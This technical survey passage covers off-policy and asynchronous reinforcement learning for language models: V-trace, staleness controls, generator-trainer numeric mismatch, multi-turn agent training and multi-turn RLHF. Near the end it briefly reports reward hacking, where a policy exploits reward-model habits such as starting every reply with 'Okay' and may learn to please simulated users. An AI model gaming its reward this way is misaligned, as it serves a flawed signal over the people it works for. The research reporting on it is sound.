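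IMPALA's correction, V-trace, therefore caps the ratios. If $w_t$ is the ratio for step $t$ and $\delta_t$ the temporal-difference error, the value model's training target for the state at step $k$ is

$$v_k=V(s_k)+\sum_{t=k}^{k+n-1}\gamma^{t-k}\Big(\prod_{i=k}^{t-1}\min(\bar c,w_i)\Big)\min(\bar\rho,w_t)\,\delta_t$$

The cap $\bar c$ affects only how fast the values converge, while $\bar\rho$ determines which policy they describe. With $\bar\rho=1$, the weights in the example are 1 and 0.2 instead of 1.8 and 0.2. The values are then those of a policy that picks "a" 83% of the time, between the old policy's 50% and the current policy's 90%. Capping therefore reduces noise but corrects only part of the mismatch.

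### The same design for language models

Asynchronous systems for language models also have generators, a buffer and a trainer. In the simplest version, according to Hugging Face, the generators prepare one batch while the trainer works on the previous one, which limits the lag to one step. Most of the 16 libraries in its survey allow a queue of several batches, and a few allow an unlimited stream.

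New weights have to travel the other way, from the trainer to the generators, and they often arrive while responses are unfinished. The libraries handle this in different ways:

| Library | What happens to unfinished responses |
|---|---|
| PipelineRL | They continue with the new weights after a gap of about 1–10 ms between two tokens |
| SkyRL, SLIME | The program stops them, keeps their text and resumes them with the new weights |
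| AReaL, PRIME-RL | They finish with the old weights, and no new responses start until the update |
| OAT | The whole batch finishes before the update |

If responses finish before the generators are updated, each one comes from a single policy, but some generators may sit idle until the longest response ends. PipelineRL, a library from ServiceNow, avoids almost all of this wait, but one response can then contain text from several versions of the policy, as with APRIL's resumed responses.

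A response written by more than one version of the policy is still usable for importance sampling if the generator stores each token's probability when it samples it. For example, version 5 might write the first 500 tokens and version 6 the next 500. The trainer compares each token's current probability with the stored one, so it does not need a single old policy for the whole response. However, if the generator keeps its old KV cache after an update, later tokens are computed from the new weights together with keys and values from the old ones. The stored probabilities are correct for that mixture, although no version of the policy would have produced them by itself.

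The open-instruct library has an optional mode that sends updated parameters one at a time during generation, so even a single token may be computed with new weights in some layers and old weights in others.

### Where staleness builds up

A response can become stale while the policy is writing it or while it waits in the buffer. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, separate the two. If version $v_t$ wrote token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens, the trainer was at version $c$ when the response ended, and it uses the response at version $j$, the average staleness is

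$$\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c-v_t)}_{\text{during generation}}+\underbrace{(j-c)}_{\text{while waiting}}$$

Suppose version 5 of the policy wrote the first half of a response, version 7 wrote the second half, and the trainer was at version 7 when generation ended. The tokens were on average 1 version stale at that point. If the trainer uses the response at version 10, the wait adds 3 more versions.

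Waiting time depends on how many responses are in the buffer. If 1,024 are waiting and each update uses 256, a response typically waits for four updates. A permanent backlog makes the data older without making the trainer faster, because the trainer is already fully occupied.

### Three controls

Most systems limit staleness in one or more of three ways:

- Discarding old samples. The program labels each response with the version that wrote it and drops it if it is too old. This wastes the computation that produced it.
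- Limiting the buffer. Generators stop when they get too far ahead. No finished work is lost, but the generators may stand idle.
- Reweighting. The trainer uses every response but multiplies its contribution by a capped importance ratio, as IMPALA did. This keeps the data but adds noise to the gradient or, because of the cap, bias.

PRIME-RL combines all three. AReaL, from Ant Group, limits how far generation can run ahead of training, and users can add importance weights capped at 5.

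An age limit also removes long responses more often than short ones, because more policy updates happen while a long response is being generated. Long responses are often answers to hard problems.

PACE, the method of Li and colleagues, is designed to avoid this by discarding responses only when the buffer holds more than a target number. With 500 responses and a target of 400, the target drop rate is 20%, smoothed over time. To choose which responses to drop, PACE counts all the time they spent waiting but discounts staleness from generation if the updated policy would still give the existing text similar probabilities.

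Li and colleagues tested PACE on math with verifiable rewards, using Qwen3 models and DAPO. At the same running time, its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 18.7% higher than that of asynchronous training without filtering. It matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time. The comparison shows that fresher data can help more than extra data. But a persistent surplus of samples suggests the run has too many GPUs assigned to generation, and moving some of them to training would reduce the backlog without discarding finished samples.

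### Staleness and the learning rate

Training on stale samples without a further correction can collapse. In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH with GRPO, keeping the generator a fixed number of updates behind the model being trained. With no lag, the run was stable. With a lag of 8 updates, reward and accuracy dropped abruptly around step 220 and did not recover. This happened around step 150 with a lag of 16 and around step 130 with a lag of 32.

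One likely cause is delayed feedback. If a thermostat's reading is ten minutes old, the heater keeps running after the room has reached 70°F. Similarly, gradients computed from stale rollouts can repeat a correction that the trainer has already made. Consecutive gradients then point in similar directions, and the policy overshoots.

Xu and colleagues observed this pattern. Consecutive gradients were nearly perpendicular in synchronous training but became strongly aligned in asynchronous training, about 40 steps before the collapse with a lag of 8 and about 70 steps before it with a lag of 16. Their method, gradient alignment control (GAC), shrinks the part of each gradient that repeats the previous one, and skips the update if the two are too similar. They report that it matches synchronous training even at high staleness. However, GAC must store the previous gradient, which takes 14 GB for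 a 7-billion-parameter model with 16-bit gradients.

#### The experiment of Song and colleagues

The number of updates alone does not determine how far two policies have drifted apart, because each update can be large or small. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, therefore varied the learning rate $\eta$ together with the synchronization interval $S$, the number of updates between weight transfers. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 MATH problems, using GRPO with a verifiable reward and no added correction for staleness. Both models gave the same results. The table shows how many updates passed before the collapse:

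| Synchronization interval | $\eta=10^{-6}$ | $\eta=5\times10^{-7}$ | $\eta=2\times10^{-7}$ | $\eta=10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 updates | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 updates | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 updates | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every run with $S\eta$ of at most $1.6\times10^{-6}$ was stable, and every run with $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more collapsed. When the interval $S$ doubled from 8 to 16, the largest stable learning rate $\eta$ tested halved. An approximately constant limit on $S\eta$ makes sense with an optimizer like Adam, whose step size depends mainly on the learning rate. After $S$ updates in similar directions, the trainer's parameters are therefore at a distance from the generator's roughly proportional to $S\eta$.

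The exact exponent is less certain because the tested learning rates were far apart. For an interval of 8, the limit lies between $2\times10^{-7}$ and $5\times10^{-7}$. Extra runs of the larger model put the limit for an interval of 32 between $8\times10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$. Quadrupling the interval therefore lowered the limit by a factor of between 2 and 6.25. This range is consistent with strict inverse proportion, which would give a factor of 4, but also with a somewhat weaker or stronger relationship.

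The time of collapse, by contrast, was inversely proportional to the learning rate and did not depend on the interval. A lower learning rate can therefore just postpone the collapse, so several hundred good updates do not show that a run is stable. To check whether seemingly stable runs would collapse later, Song and colleagues continued four runs with an interval of 32 and learning rates of $5\times10^{-8}$ to $8\times10^{-8}$ for about 1,400 updates. None collapsed, although each ran more than twice as long as an unstable run would have lasted under the inverse relationship.

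An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also collapsed after a time inversely proportional to the learning rate, but each run lasted twice as long as the corresponding Llama run. The limits therefore have to be measured separately for each model and training setup. Most settings were run only once, although three runs of the larger Llama model with an interval of 32 collapsed at the same times.

These results partly disagree with those of Xu and colleagues, whose runs collapsed sooner when the lag was larger. Measurement may explain part of the disagreement, because Song and colleagues recorded a collapse only at the next weight transfer. With an interval of 32 updates, they could not distinguish a collapse at update 5 from one at update 30. Their theory also allows the interval to affect when a run collapses if it is only slightly unstable. The two groups also differ on how well gradient alignment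 warns of a collapse. Near the limit of stability, Song and colleagues saw alignment rise only shortly before the collapse, which leaves little time to react.

For plain GRPO, these limits reduce the benefit of asynchronous training. If doubling the interval means halving the learning rate, the policy may need about twice as many updates to move as far. A longer interval then helps only if it makes each update much faster. This is why much of the work in 2026 is on corrections that allow more staleness at the same learning rate.

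### Correcting the advantages too

A token's importance ratio corrects for how often the current policy would choose that token, but not for the text that follows, which the old policy also generated. In the earlier two-token example, only the response "ab" earns a reward. Suppose the old policy picked "b" after "a" half the time, and the current policy does so 80% of the time. The expected reward after "a" is now 0.8, but the old responses that start with "a" average only 0.5. Even with the correct ratio for the first token, the trainer underestimates that token's advantage.

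*COPC* (Hu, Zhou et al., 2026) calls this advantage staleness. Its method, a variant of PPO with a value model, ignores a token in the policy update if the token's importance ratio is too far from 1. It also multiplies later temporal-difference errors by clipped ratios when it computes values and advantages. In the example, the exact ratios for the second token are 1.6 for "b" and 0.4 for "a", which give the correct value of 0.8 after "a". Clipping the ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2 gives a value of 0.6, which removes a third of the error.

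Hu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math problems with tools and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on questions that required searching Wikipedia. The table gives average accuracy in percent, over five math benchmarks and seven search benchmarks.

| Method | Math | Search |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a correction for staleness | 43.6 | 37.4 |
| V-trace | 45.4 | 37.8 |
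| DAPO | 46.4 | 41.3 |
| AReaL | 48.3 | 41.8 |
| COPC without the advantage correction | 48.1 | 40.8 |
| COPC | 50.3 | 44.6 |

The last two rows differ only in the advantage correction, so it accounts for 2.2 points on math and 3.8 on search. The correction also appears to help stability. On search, COPC stayed stable, but without the correction it deteriorated late in training, as did most of the other asynchronous methods.

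The best strength for one correction depended on the strength of the other. Loosening the limit on the advantage ratios improved accuracy when the program used a strict rule for ignoring tokens, but reduced accuracy when it ignored fewer tokens. This held for lags of 8, 12 and 16 updates.

In a separate test on the 2025 AIME, COPC was stable at lags from 8 to 64 updates and ended with similar accuracy. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one model and one benchmark. Song and colleagues' argument also implies that a lag of 64 can mean a large or a small difference between policies, depending on the learning rate.

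On math, a training step took 411 seconds with synchronous PPO, 237 with asynchronous PPO and 239 with COPC. COPC's steps were about 1.7 times as fast as synchronous PPO's, and nearly all of that gain came from asynchronous execution. However, each GPU processed only 1.36 times as many tokens per second with COPC (837, up from 615). A COPC step therefore used about 20% fewer tokens per GPU, so the 1.7 overstates the gain in hardware efficiency.

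### Reusing recent responses

If training works with slightly old samples, it can also use them more than once. In *ReFlow*, Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) argue that a lag of one policy version is too short to hide the delay from the slowest responses, while longer lags bring diminishing gains in speed. With a 4-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, they measured idle time of up to 60% of an iteration, depending on how the GPUs were split between generating responses and training.

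ReFlow fills part of each training batch with recent responses that the trainer has already used. This is a limited form of the experience replay used in deep Q-learning. Because it needs fewer new responses, ReFlow can move GPUs from generation to training within seconds. On up to 128 GPUs, it raised training throughput by up to 2.06 times over earlier systems, with comparable or better model performance.

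Reusing a fixed share of the previous step's responses slowed learning and lowered the final accuracy, so ReFlow selects which responses to reuse and limits their age. Throughput alone is therefore a poor measure of replay, because the policy may learn less from a reused response than from a new one.

### What changes with a learned reward

The experiments on staleness in GAC, COPC, PACE and the work of Song and colleagues all used verifiable rewards, so their numerical limits may not apply to RLHF. A learned reward depends only on the prompt and the response, so an old response keeps its score as long as the reward model stays the same. If developers retrain the reward model during the run, responses in the buffer may still have scores from the old one, so rescoring them is safer.

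The KL penalty depends on the policy's current probabilities, so the trainer has to recompute it when the policy changes. The penalty may also make RLHF more tolerant of stale samples, as it did in Shah and colleagues' runs with verifiable rewards.

### Different probabilities from the same weights

A run can be off-policy even with no staleness. The generators typically use a program built for fast text generation, such as vLLM or SGLang, while a different program trains the policy. The two programs can compute slightly different probabilities for the same token even with identical weights.

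One cause is rounding. The common 16-bit format bf16 keeps only eight significant binary digits, so rounding can change a number by up to about 0.4%. As a result, the sum of several numbers can depend on the order in which they are added. Adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, because bf16 has no number between 256 and 258 and rounds 257 down to 256. Adding the two ones first gives 258. GPUs usually add at higher precision, which makes these errors much smaller but does not eliminate them.

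The order of additions depends on the kernels, the low-level GPU programs that carry out each operation. Generation and training use different kernels because generation produces one token at a time, while training processes whole responses. Some kernels also divide the work differently for different batch sizes, so the same response can get slightly different probabilities depending on how many others the GPU processes with it.

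Mixture-of-experts models can amplify small numerical differences. For each token, a small network called the router scores the experts and picks the highest-scoring ones. If two experts score 0.3001 and 0.3000, a rounding error can reverse their order. The token then passes through different parameters, and its probability may change noticeably.

#### Why the trainer may not notice

PPO and GRPO programs often recompute the probabilities of all sampled tokens in the training program before the first update. They then use these as the old policy's probabilities, so every ratio starts at exactly 1 and the difference from the generator remains hidden. The full importance ratio for a token has two factors:

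$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu(y_t)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the policy as the generator computed it, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy in the training program before the update. PPO's clipping limits only the factor $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$. To account for the mismatch, the trainer can multiply the token's contribution by the other factor, $\pi_{\text{old}}/\mu$, up to a cap. This requires the generator to store the probabilities it used.

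The same split helps with stale samples. AReaL uses clipping to limit how far an update moves from a recent version of the policy, and a separate weight to correct for the older version that generated the sample.

#### Removing the difference at its source

Developers can also try to make the two programs agree more closely by using fp16 instead of bf16 in both. fp16 has three more bits of precision, so its rounding errors are eight times smaller. But it covers a much narrower range of numbers. Its maximum is 65,504, and very small gradients become zero unless the program scales them up first.

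Developers can also write kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This makes generation reproducible but may slow it down, because the kernels cannot adapt to the workload. To match generation exactly, the training program must also perform the same operations in the same order.

For mixture-of-experts models, the generator can record which experts it used for each token, and the trainer can then use the same ones. This is called routing replay. The records take little space. With 60 layers, eight experts per token and one byte per choice, an 8,000-token response needs about 3.8 MB. Routing replay prevents the trainer from switching to different experts, but the ordinary rounding differences between the trainer and the generator remain.

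### How small differences compound

Because a response's importance ratio multiplies those of its tokens, even tiny differences add up over a long text. If every token has a ratio of 1.001, a response of 8,000 tokens has a ratio of

$$1.001^{8000}\approx3{,}000$$

If every token's ratio is 0.999 instead, the result is about 1/3,000. Differences of a tenth of a percent per token can determine whether a response dominates the batch or has almost no effect.

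Rounding errors vary from token to token and partly cancel. If each token's ratio is independently 0.1% too high or too low, the ratio for a response of 8,000 tokens is typically off by only about 9%. Larger differences are still a problem. If the logarithms of the token ratios are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.03, and their mean makes the expected ratio exactly 1, half of the ratios for responses of that length are below 0.03. On average, about 2 responses in a batch of 512 would account for half of the total weight.

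Exact importance sampling for whole responses is therefore correct on average but far too noisy for long text. Practical methods reduce the noise in different ways but introduce some bias.

PPO and GRPO use a separate ratio for each token, which avoids multiplying thousands of numbers. In the example, nearly all of these ratios lie well within the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. But the old policy also generated the text before and after each token, and a token's own ratio does not correct for that. Token-level ratios are therefore an approximation that works best while the two policies are close.

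Truncating the ratios caps the largest weights. A cap of 5 keeps the response with a ratio of 3,000 from dominating the batch, but the weighted average is then a biased estimate of the average under the current policy.

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a variant of GRPO, uses the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s(y)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

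For the response with a ratio of 3,000, this gives 1.001 again. GSPO clips each response as a whole, which matches how the reward is assigned. One token whose ratio doubles because of a change of expert raises the geometric mean over 8,000 tokens by less than 0.01%. The clipping range has to be much narrower than PPO's, since even a mean of 1.01 would correspond to a response ratio of about $4\times10^{34}$. Because of the root, $s(y)$ is not a true importance ratio, so weighting by it does not give the exact average under the current policy.

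*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the ratio for the whole response but limits its average over the group. Suppose four responses to a prompt have ratios of 4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the limit is 1.2. The average is 1.375, so the method multiplies all four ratios by about 0.87. A rule that discards every response with a ratio above 1.2 would lose the response with a ratio of 4, the only one that has become more likely under the current policy. Rescaling the group preserves the direction of its gradient and only shortens the step.

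For a fixed pair of policies, the bias from this rescaling provably disappears as the group grows, because the average ratio approaches 1. Clipping each response separately can leave a bias however large the group is. In the paper's experiments with Qwen3 models, the rescaling method performed best of the stable methods when delays were long. The proof is less reassuring for very long responses. If 2 responses in 512 account for half the total weight, the average ratio in a group of 8 or 16 will usually be far from 1.

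## Multi-turn tasks, where an outside environment returns

In a conversation or a task with tools, the model writes only part of the text. After each of its messages, a user replies or a program returns a result.

### Hidden states and unknown transitions

*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) describes multi-turn tasks as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP adds to an MDP a set of observations and a rule that determines which observation the agent receives. The agent never sees the state itself. In a text adventure, the state is the whole game world, an action might be "go south", and the observation might be "You are in front of a garden".

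The policy therefore has to act on its history, which consists of the task, its own earlier actions and the observations so far. One can treat this history as the state of an ordinary MDP, but its transitions are random from the policy's point of view, even if the game follows fixed rules, because two games with the same history can have different rooms behind the next door.

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a function that computes an average price and crashes when the list of prices is empty. The hidden state includes every file on the machine, the installed packages and the grader's tests.

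| Turn | Hidden state before the action | Action | Observation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bug present | Edits the file to return 0 if the list is missing | "File saved" | 0 |
| 2 | Bug present | Runs the project's test | "ZeroDivisionError" | 0 |
| 3 | Bug present | Edits the file to return 0 if the list is empty | "File saved" | 0 |
| 4 | Bug fixed | Runs the test again | "1 passed" | 0 |
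| 5 | Bug fixed | Reports that the work is done | None, the episode ends | 1, because the grader's tests pass |

Several simplifications of single-response training fail here:

- The next state is no longer the old text plus one token. After turn 2 it also contains an error message that only the test program could produce.
- The text no longer describes the whole situation. Another file may depend on the old behaviour of the function, and the agent will not know this unless it looks.
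- Restarting from the middle takes extra work. To try a different third turn, the trainer has to restore the files as well as the text.
- The policy is no longer the only source of randomness. A test may time out in one rollout and finish in another.

The last point also makes advantages noisier. Suppose the agent will succeed after turn 1 with probability 0.9 if the test passes and 0.5 if it fails, and both results are equally likely given what the agent knows. The value before the test is 0.7, so the same action changes the value by +0.2 or −0.2 depending on the result. When a model writes a single response, the change in value after a token is exactly that token's advantage, but here the change also includes the randomness of the test result.

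### Tokens and turns as actions

An action can still be a single token. Most tokens extend the message, but the token that ends a turn passes control to the environment, whose reply becomes part of the next state. Wang and Ammanabrolu place each turn's reward on this token because the environment carries out a command only after the model has finished writing it.

Alternatively, an action can be a whole message. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Lang and colleagues, 2024) defines a contextual MDP in which the state $x_h$ is the conversation up to turn $h$, the action $y_h$ is the model's message, and the next state adds that message and the environment's random reply. This reduces to the contextual bandit when there is only one turn, and to the token-level MDP when each action is a single token and the environment never replies.

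Both descriptions lead to the same rule about which tokens to train on. If $o_h$ is the reply to message $y_h$, the log-probability of a rollout, leaving aside the choice of prompt, is

$$\sum_h\Big[\sum_i\log\pi_\theta(y_{h,i}\mid x_h,y_{h,<i})+\log P(o_h\mid x_h,y_h)\Big]$$

The second term does not depend on the policy's parameters, so its gradient is zero, like that of the transition terms in REINFORCE. Training programs therefore mask the tokens that users and tools wrote, leaving them out of the loss. Without the mask, a successful rollout would also make the model more likely to write "ZeroDivisionError" itself after it runs a test. The masked tokens stay in the context, so the model still learns how to respond to them.

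### Credit and exploration over many turns

The coding agent's first edit achieved nothing and its third turn fixed the bug, but an algorithm that assigns one advantage per rollout reinforces both equally. The problem grows with task length. *Forge* (2026), an account by the Chinese company MiniMax of its RL system for agents, describes tasks in which one outcome depends on thousands of actions in a context of up to 200,000 tokens.

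Several methods give credit to individual turns. According to *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), some branch from an intermediate state to compare different continuations, and others group repeated visits to the same state. ArCHer, an earlier method, learns the value of whole messages and uses it to guide token-level training. MiniMax adds rewards during the task, such as a penalty for faulty tool calls, and calculates each action's advantage using only the rewards that come after it. It also rewards finishing sooner than other attempts, which encourages an agent to run tools in parallel. Wang and Ammanabrolu found that rewards at each turn sped up training, but that performance and stability depended heavily on the algorithm.

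Exploration also becomes more like standard RL, because the agent has to find out how its environment works. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with PPO on text adventures whose shortest solution took four steps. Its success rate was 55% with a limit of 6 steps per attempt, 73% with 8 and 88% with 16. The 15-point gain from 8 to 16 steps is substantial, though Wang and Ammanabrolu call it negligible and the untrained model also gained 8 points from the longer limit.

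On programming tasks, a trained 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 3% to 22% when the limit on tool calls increased from 10 to 40 and the token limit doubled. The untrained model stayed at 3% to 4%, so the higher limits helped only after training. Because both limits changed, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of more tool calls. The main evaluation set also had only 25 tasks.

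Some of what the agents learned carried over to harder games. An agent trained on games with eight rooms and three objects solved 51% of games with eight rooms and twelve objects, the same share as an agent trained directly on the twelve-object games.

### One rollout per prompt

GRPO's group baseline is poorly suited to long agent tasks for two reasons. The trainer can't compute any advantages until the slowest attempt in the group ends, so if one of eight attempts takes two hours, the other seven become stale before the trainer can use them. A group also requires several attempts from the same starting point. A program can copy a test machine eight times, but a real user usually has the conversation only once.

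Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use one rollout per prompt and send it to the trainer as soon as it ends. Their method, SAO, gets its baseline from a value model and changes how that model learns and how the trainer uses it:

1. The value model trains on a large set of rollouts before RL begins, and then gets two updates for every policy update.
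2. Its attention layers stay frozen during RL, because they were the main source of unstable gradients.
3. Advantage estimation skips the environment's text. The temporal-difference error at the end of a message uses the value at the first token of the model's next message: $\delta=r+\gamma V(a_{i+1,\text{first}})-V(a_{i,\text{last}})$.
4. The trainer ignores a token if its importance ratio falls outside a fixed range, whatever the sign of its advantage. For math, the range is 0.7 to 6.

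Hou and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters on math problems with a Python tool and on programming tasks. The GRPO runs in the table use the same rule for ignoring tokens, because ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | GRPO | SAO |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (math) | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME (math) | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 27.0 | 29.8 |

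The programming model scored 23.0% before RL. SAO's lead over GRPO is 14 of the 500 problems in SWE-Bench Verified, which could be partly due to chance. The two methods also differed in more than the baseline. Each batch had 128 rollouts, but GRPO's came from 16 prompts and SAO's from 128, so SAO trained on a wider range of problems at each step.

Stronger evidence for the value model comes from a version of SAO that replaced it with the average of each prompt's last eight rewards. It scored 79.8% on AIME 2025 and 55.3% on BeyondAIME, about the same as the model before RL. An accurate baseline seems essential when each prompt gets only one rollout.

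Hou and colleagues also tested computing values and advantages per turn. After 400 steps, token-level values gave 89.8% on AIME 2025, while the better of two turn-level versions gave 87.3%. Shani and colleagues had chosen turn-level values for their dialogue experiments because their theory treats each message as one action, but they did not compare them with token-level values.

Group baselines remain in use for large agent runs. MiniMax's algorithm samples a group of attempts per task, as did the main experiments with RollArt, a training system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba. Hou and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to RLHF without tools or to shorter tasks with frequent rewards. But SAO has been used at large scale to train GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters.

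### Human preferences over conversations

Most RLHF for chatbots treats a conversation as a series of separate prompts. The policy writes the next reply to a stored conversation, and the reward model scores that reply alone. This can penalize a good strategy, such as asking for details when a user's question is vague. A direct answer may look better, and a labeler can't tell which works better without seeing how the conversation continues.

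Shani and colleagues instead compare two complete conversations that start from the same prompt, and develop two algorithms for this feedback. Multi-turn RLHF fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to the comparisons and gives its score at the end of the conversation, with a KL penalty at every turn. Multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO) extends Nash learning, so it rewards the policy for conversations that a preference model favours over those generated by the current policy.

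For a version of MTPO that stores a separate probability for each message, they prove that the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy after $t$ updates is at most

$$\frac{32\,H\,Q^2}{\alpha^2(t+1)}$$

where $H$ is the number of turns, $\alpha$ the strength of the KL penalty and $Q$ the largest possible size of an action's value. Their bound on $Q$ can itself grow in proportion to $H$, so the guarantee may weaken with the cube of the number of turns.

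They tested the algorithms on conversations in which a teacher model explains a topic to a student model. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, supplied the preferences in place of people. It also judged the results below, which are for policies with 3 billion parameters.

| Comparison | Share won by the first |
|---|---|
| Single-turn RLHF against supervised model | 70.5% |
| Multi-turn RLHF against supervised model | 89.9% |
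| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 82.0% |
| Best version of MTPO against multi-turn RLHF | 86.1% |

With a 770-million-parameter model, multi-turn RLHF won only 54.8% of comparisons with single-turn RLHF, so the size of the benefit varies. Another baseline evaluated each reply by continuing the conversation from it and comparing the outcomes. Multi-turn RLHF won 59% of comparisons with this baseline, as judged by a smaller model. One likely reason is that the continuations came from an earlier policy, so the evaluations became outdated as training changed how conversations would continue.

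In a second task, a model sold cars and the true reward was the sale price. Standard RL on the price averaged 58.4, and MTPO reached 58.6 using a preference model trained on comparisons of conversations. Multi-turn RLHF reached 53.2. Comparisons of whole conversations can therefore be enough to learn a multi-turn strategy, although the experiments do not show how consistently people would make such comparisons.

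Later work has extended the idea. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes versions of DPO for whole conversations. The *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes RLHF for an audio model on a mix of conversations and single prompts, with preference comparisons as the main reward. The model learns from the conversations to stay consistent between turns, and the single prompts allow longer reasoning.

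*Iterative Policy Optimization* notes that pairwise preferences over long conversations are often impractical to collect, so it scores new replies to logged conversations without generating the turns that would follow. Training on complete new conversations requires a real or simulated user to respond to the policy, and *DIAL* (2025) calls realistic user simulators indispensable for this. A simulator adds another source of error, because the policy may learn to please simulated users in ways that would not work on real ones.

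Longer conversations do not remove over-optimization either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a policy in conversations with simulated users, where the reward was the average of the reward model's scores for the policy's replies. The reward model saw the earlier turns, so it could in principle have penalized repeated habits, such as starting every reply with "Okay", but the policy exploited the same patterns as in single-turn training. This result does not test the approach of Shani and colleagues, which uses judgments of whole conversations rather than an average of scores for individual replies.

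### Waiting for the environment

When a model uses tools, the environment can be a slow part of training, as it was in classic deep RL. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) timed runs in which an 8-billion-parameter model fixed software bugs, each in its own isolated copy of a computer system. A training step took 366 seconds on average, of which generation took 54%, training 23% and starting the environments 15%. When some environments failed to start in time, the average rose to 513 seconds. In production, such failures occurred about once every ten steps.

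The number of turns also affects which GPU works best. After each reply from the environment, the model must process the new text before writing. This stage, called prefill, depends mainly on arithmetic speed, while writing depends on memory speed. For a game with 20 to 100 turns, two H800 GPUs, which are fast at arithmetic, cut rollout time by up to 47% compared with six H20s of similar total cost. For math problems with few turns and long reasoning, the H20s were faster by 21% to 51%.

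RollArt assigns each kind of task to the GPUs that suit it better and runs the environments on ordinary processors. Each rollout proceeds at its own pace, so a slow test delays only its own rollout. When training a 32-billion-parameter model to a fixed score, RollArt completed steps 2.05 times as fast as an improved synchronous system, 1.35 times as fast as a system that trains on the previous step's rollouts, and 1.31 times as fast as AReaL. RollArt's developers rebuilt the competing methods in their own code, so the results compare scheduling methods, not the original programs. RollArt's hardware was also about 17% cheaper.

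RollArt also moves a frozen reward model from dedicated GPUs to a shared service. On dedicated GPUs, one such model used only 6% of their capacity because it sat idle between batches of finished rollouts. Moving it raised utilization to 88% and cut rollout time from 158 to 77 seconds, mainly because the four freed GPUs could generate text instead.

Alibaba also used RollArt for a week on more than 3,000 GPUs to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters on math and programming. The average number of turns ranged from 1 to 48 across task types, and the longest rollouts had over 40 times as many turns as the mean. Even with asynchronous training, the slowest step took 1.5 hours, and the training GPUs spent up to 62% of a step waiting for rollouts.

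MiniMax reports that it trained its M2.5 model with Forge on more than 100,000 agent scaffolds and environments, at millions of samples a day. A scaffold is the program around a model that manages its prompts and tools. Rollouts lasted from seconds to hours. To keep quick tasks from dominating the data, Forge takes finished rollouts only from a window at the front of the queue, for example the first 30%, and waits for the slow ones in that window before moving on. These figures are the company's own and have not been independently checked. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a later paper, gives the original M2's size as 229.9 billion parameters, of which 9.8 billion are active for each token.

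Agents on long tasks often drop or summarize old tool results, so Forge also trains the model to work with a shortened history. MiniMax treats this shortening as an action of the agent and includes it in the rollouts, because models performed worse when it was introduced only after training.

A shortened history also prevents the trainer from processing a rollout as one continuous text. If the trainer treats each turn as a separate sample, it reprocesses the shared beginning every time. Forge merges samples with the same beginning and processes that part once, which MiniMax says makes training 40 times as fast. With $n$ turns of equal length and no shortening, separate samples contain $(n+1)/2$ times as much text as the merged version, so a 40-fold reduction would require about 79 turns. A trainer that already processed each conversation as a single sequence would gain much less.
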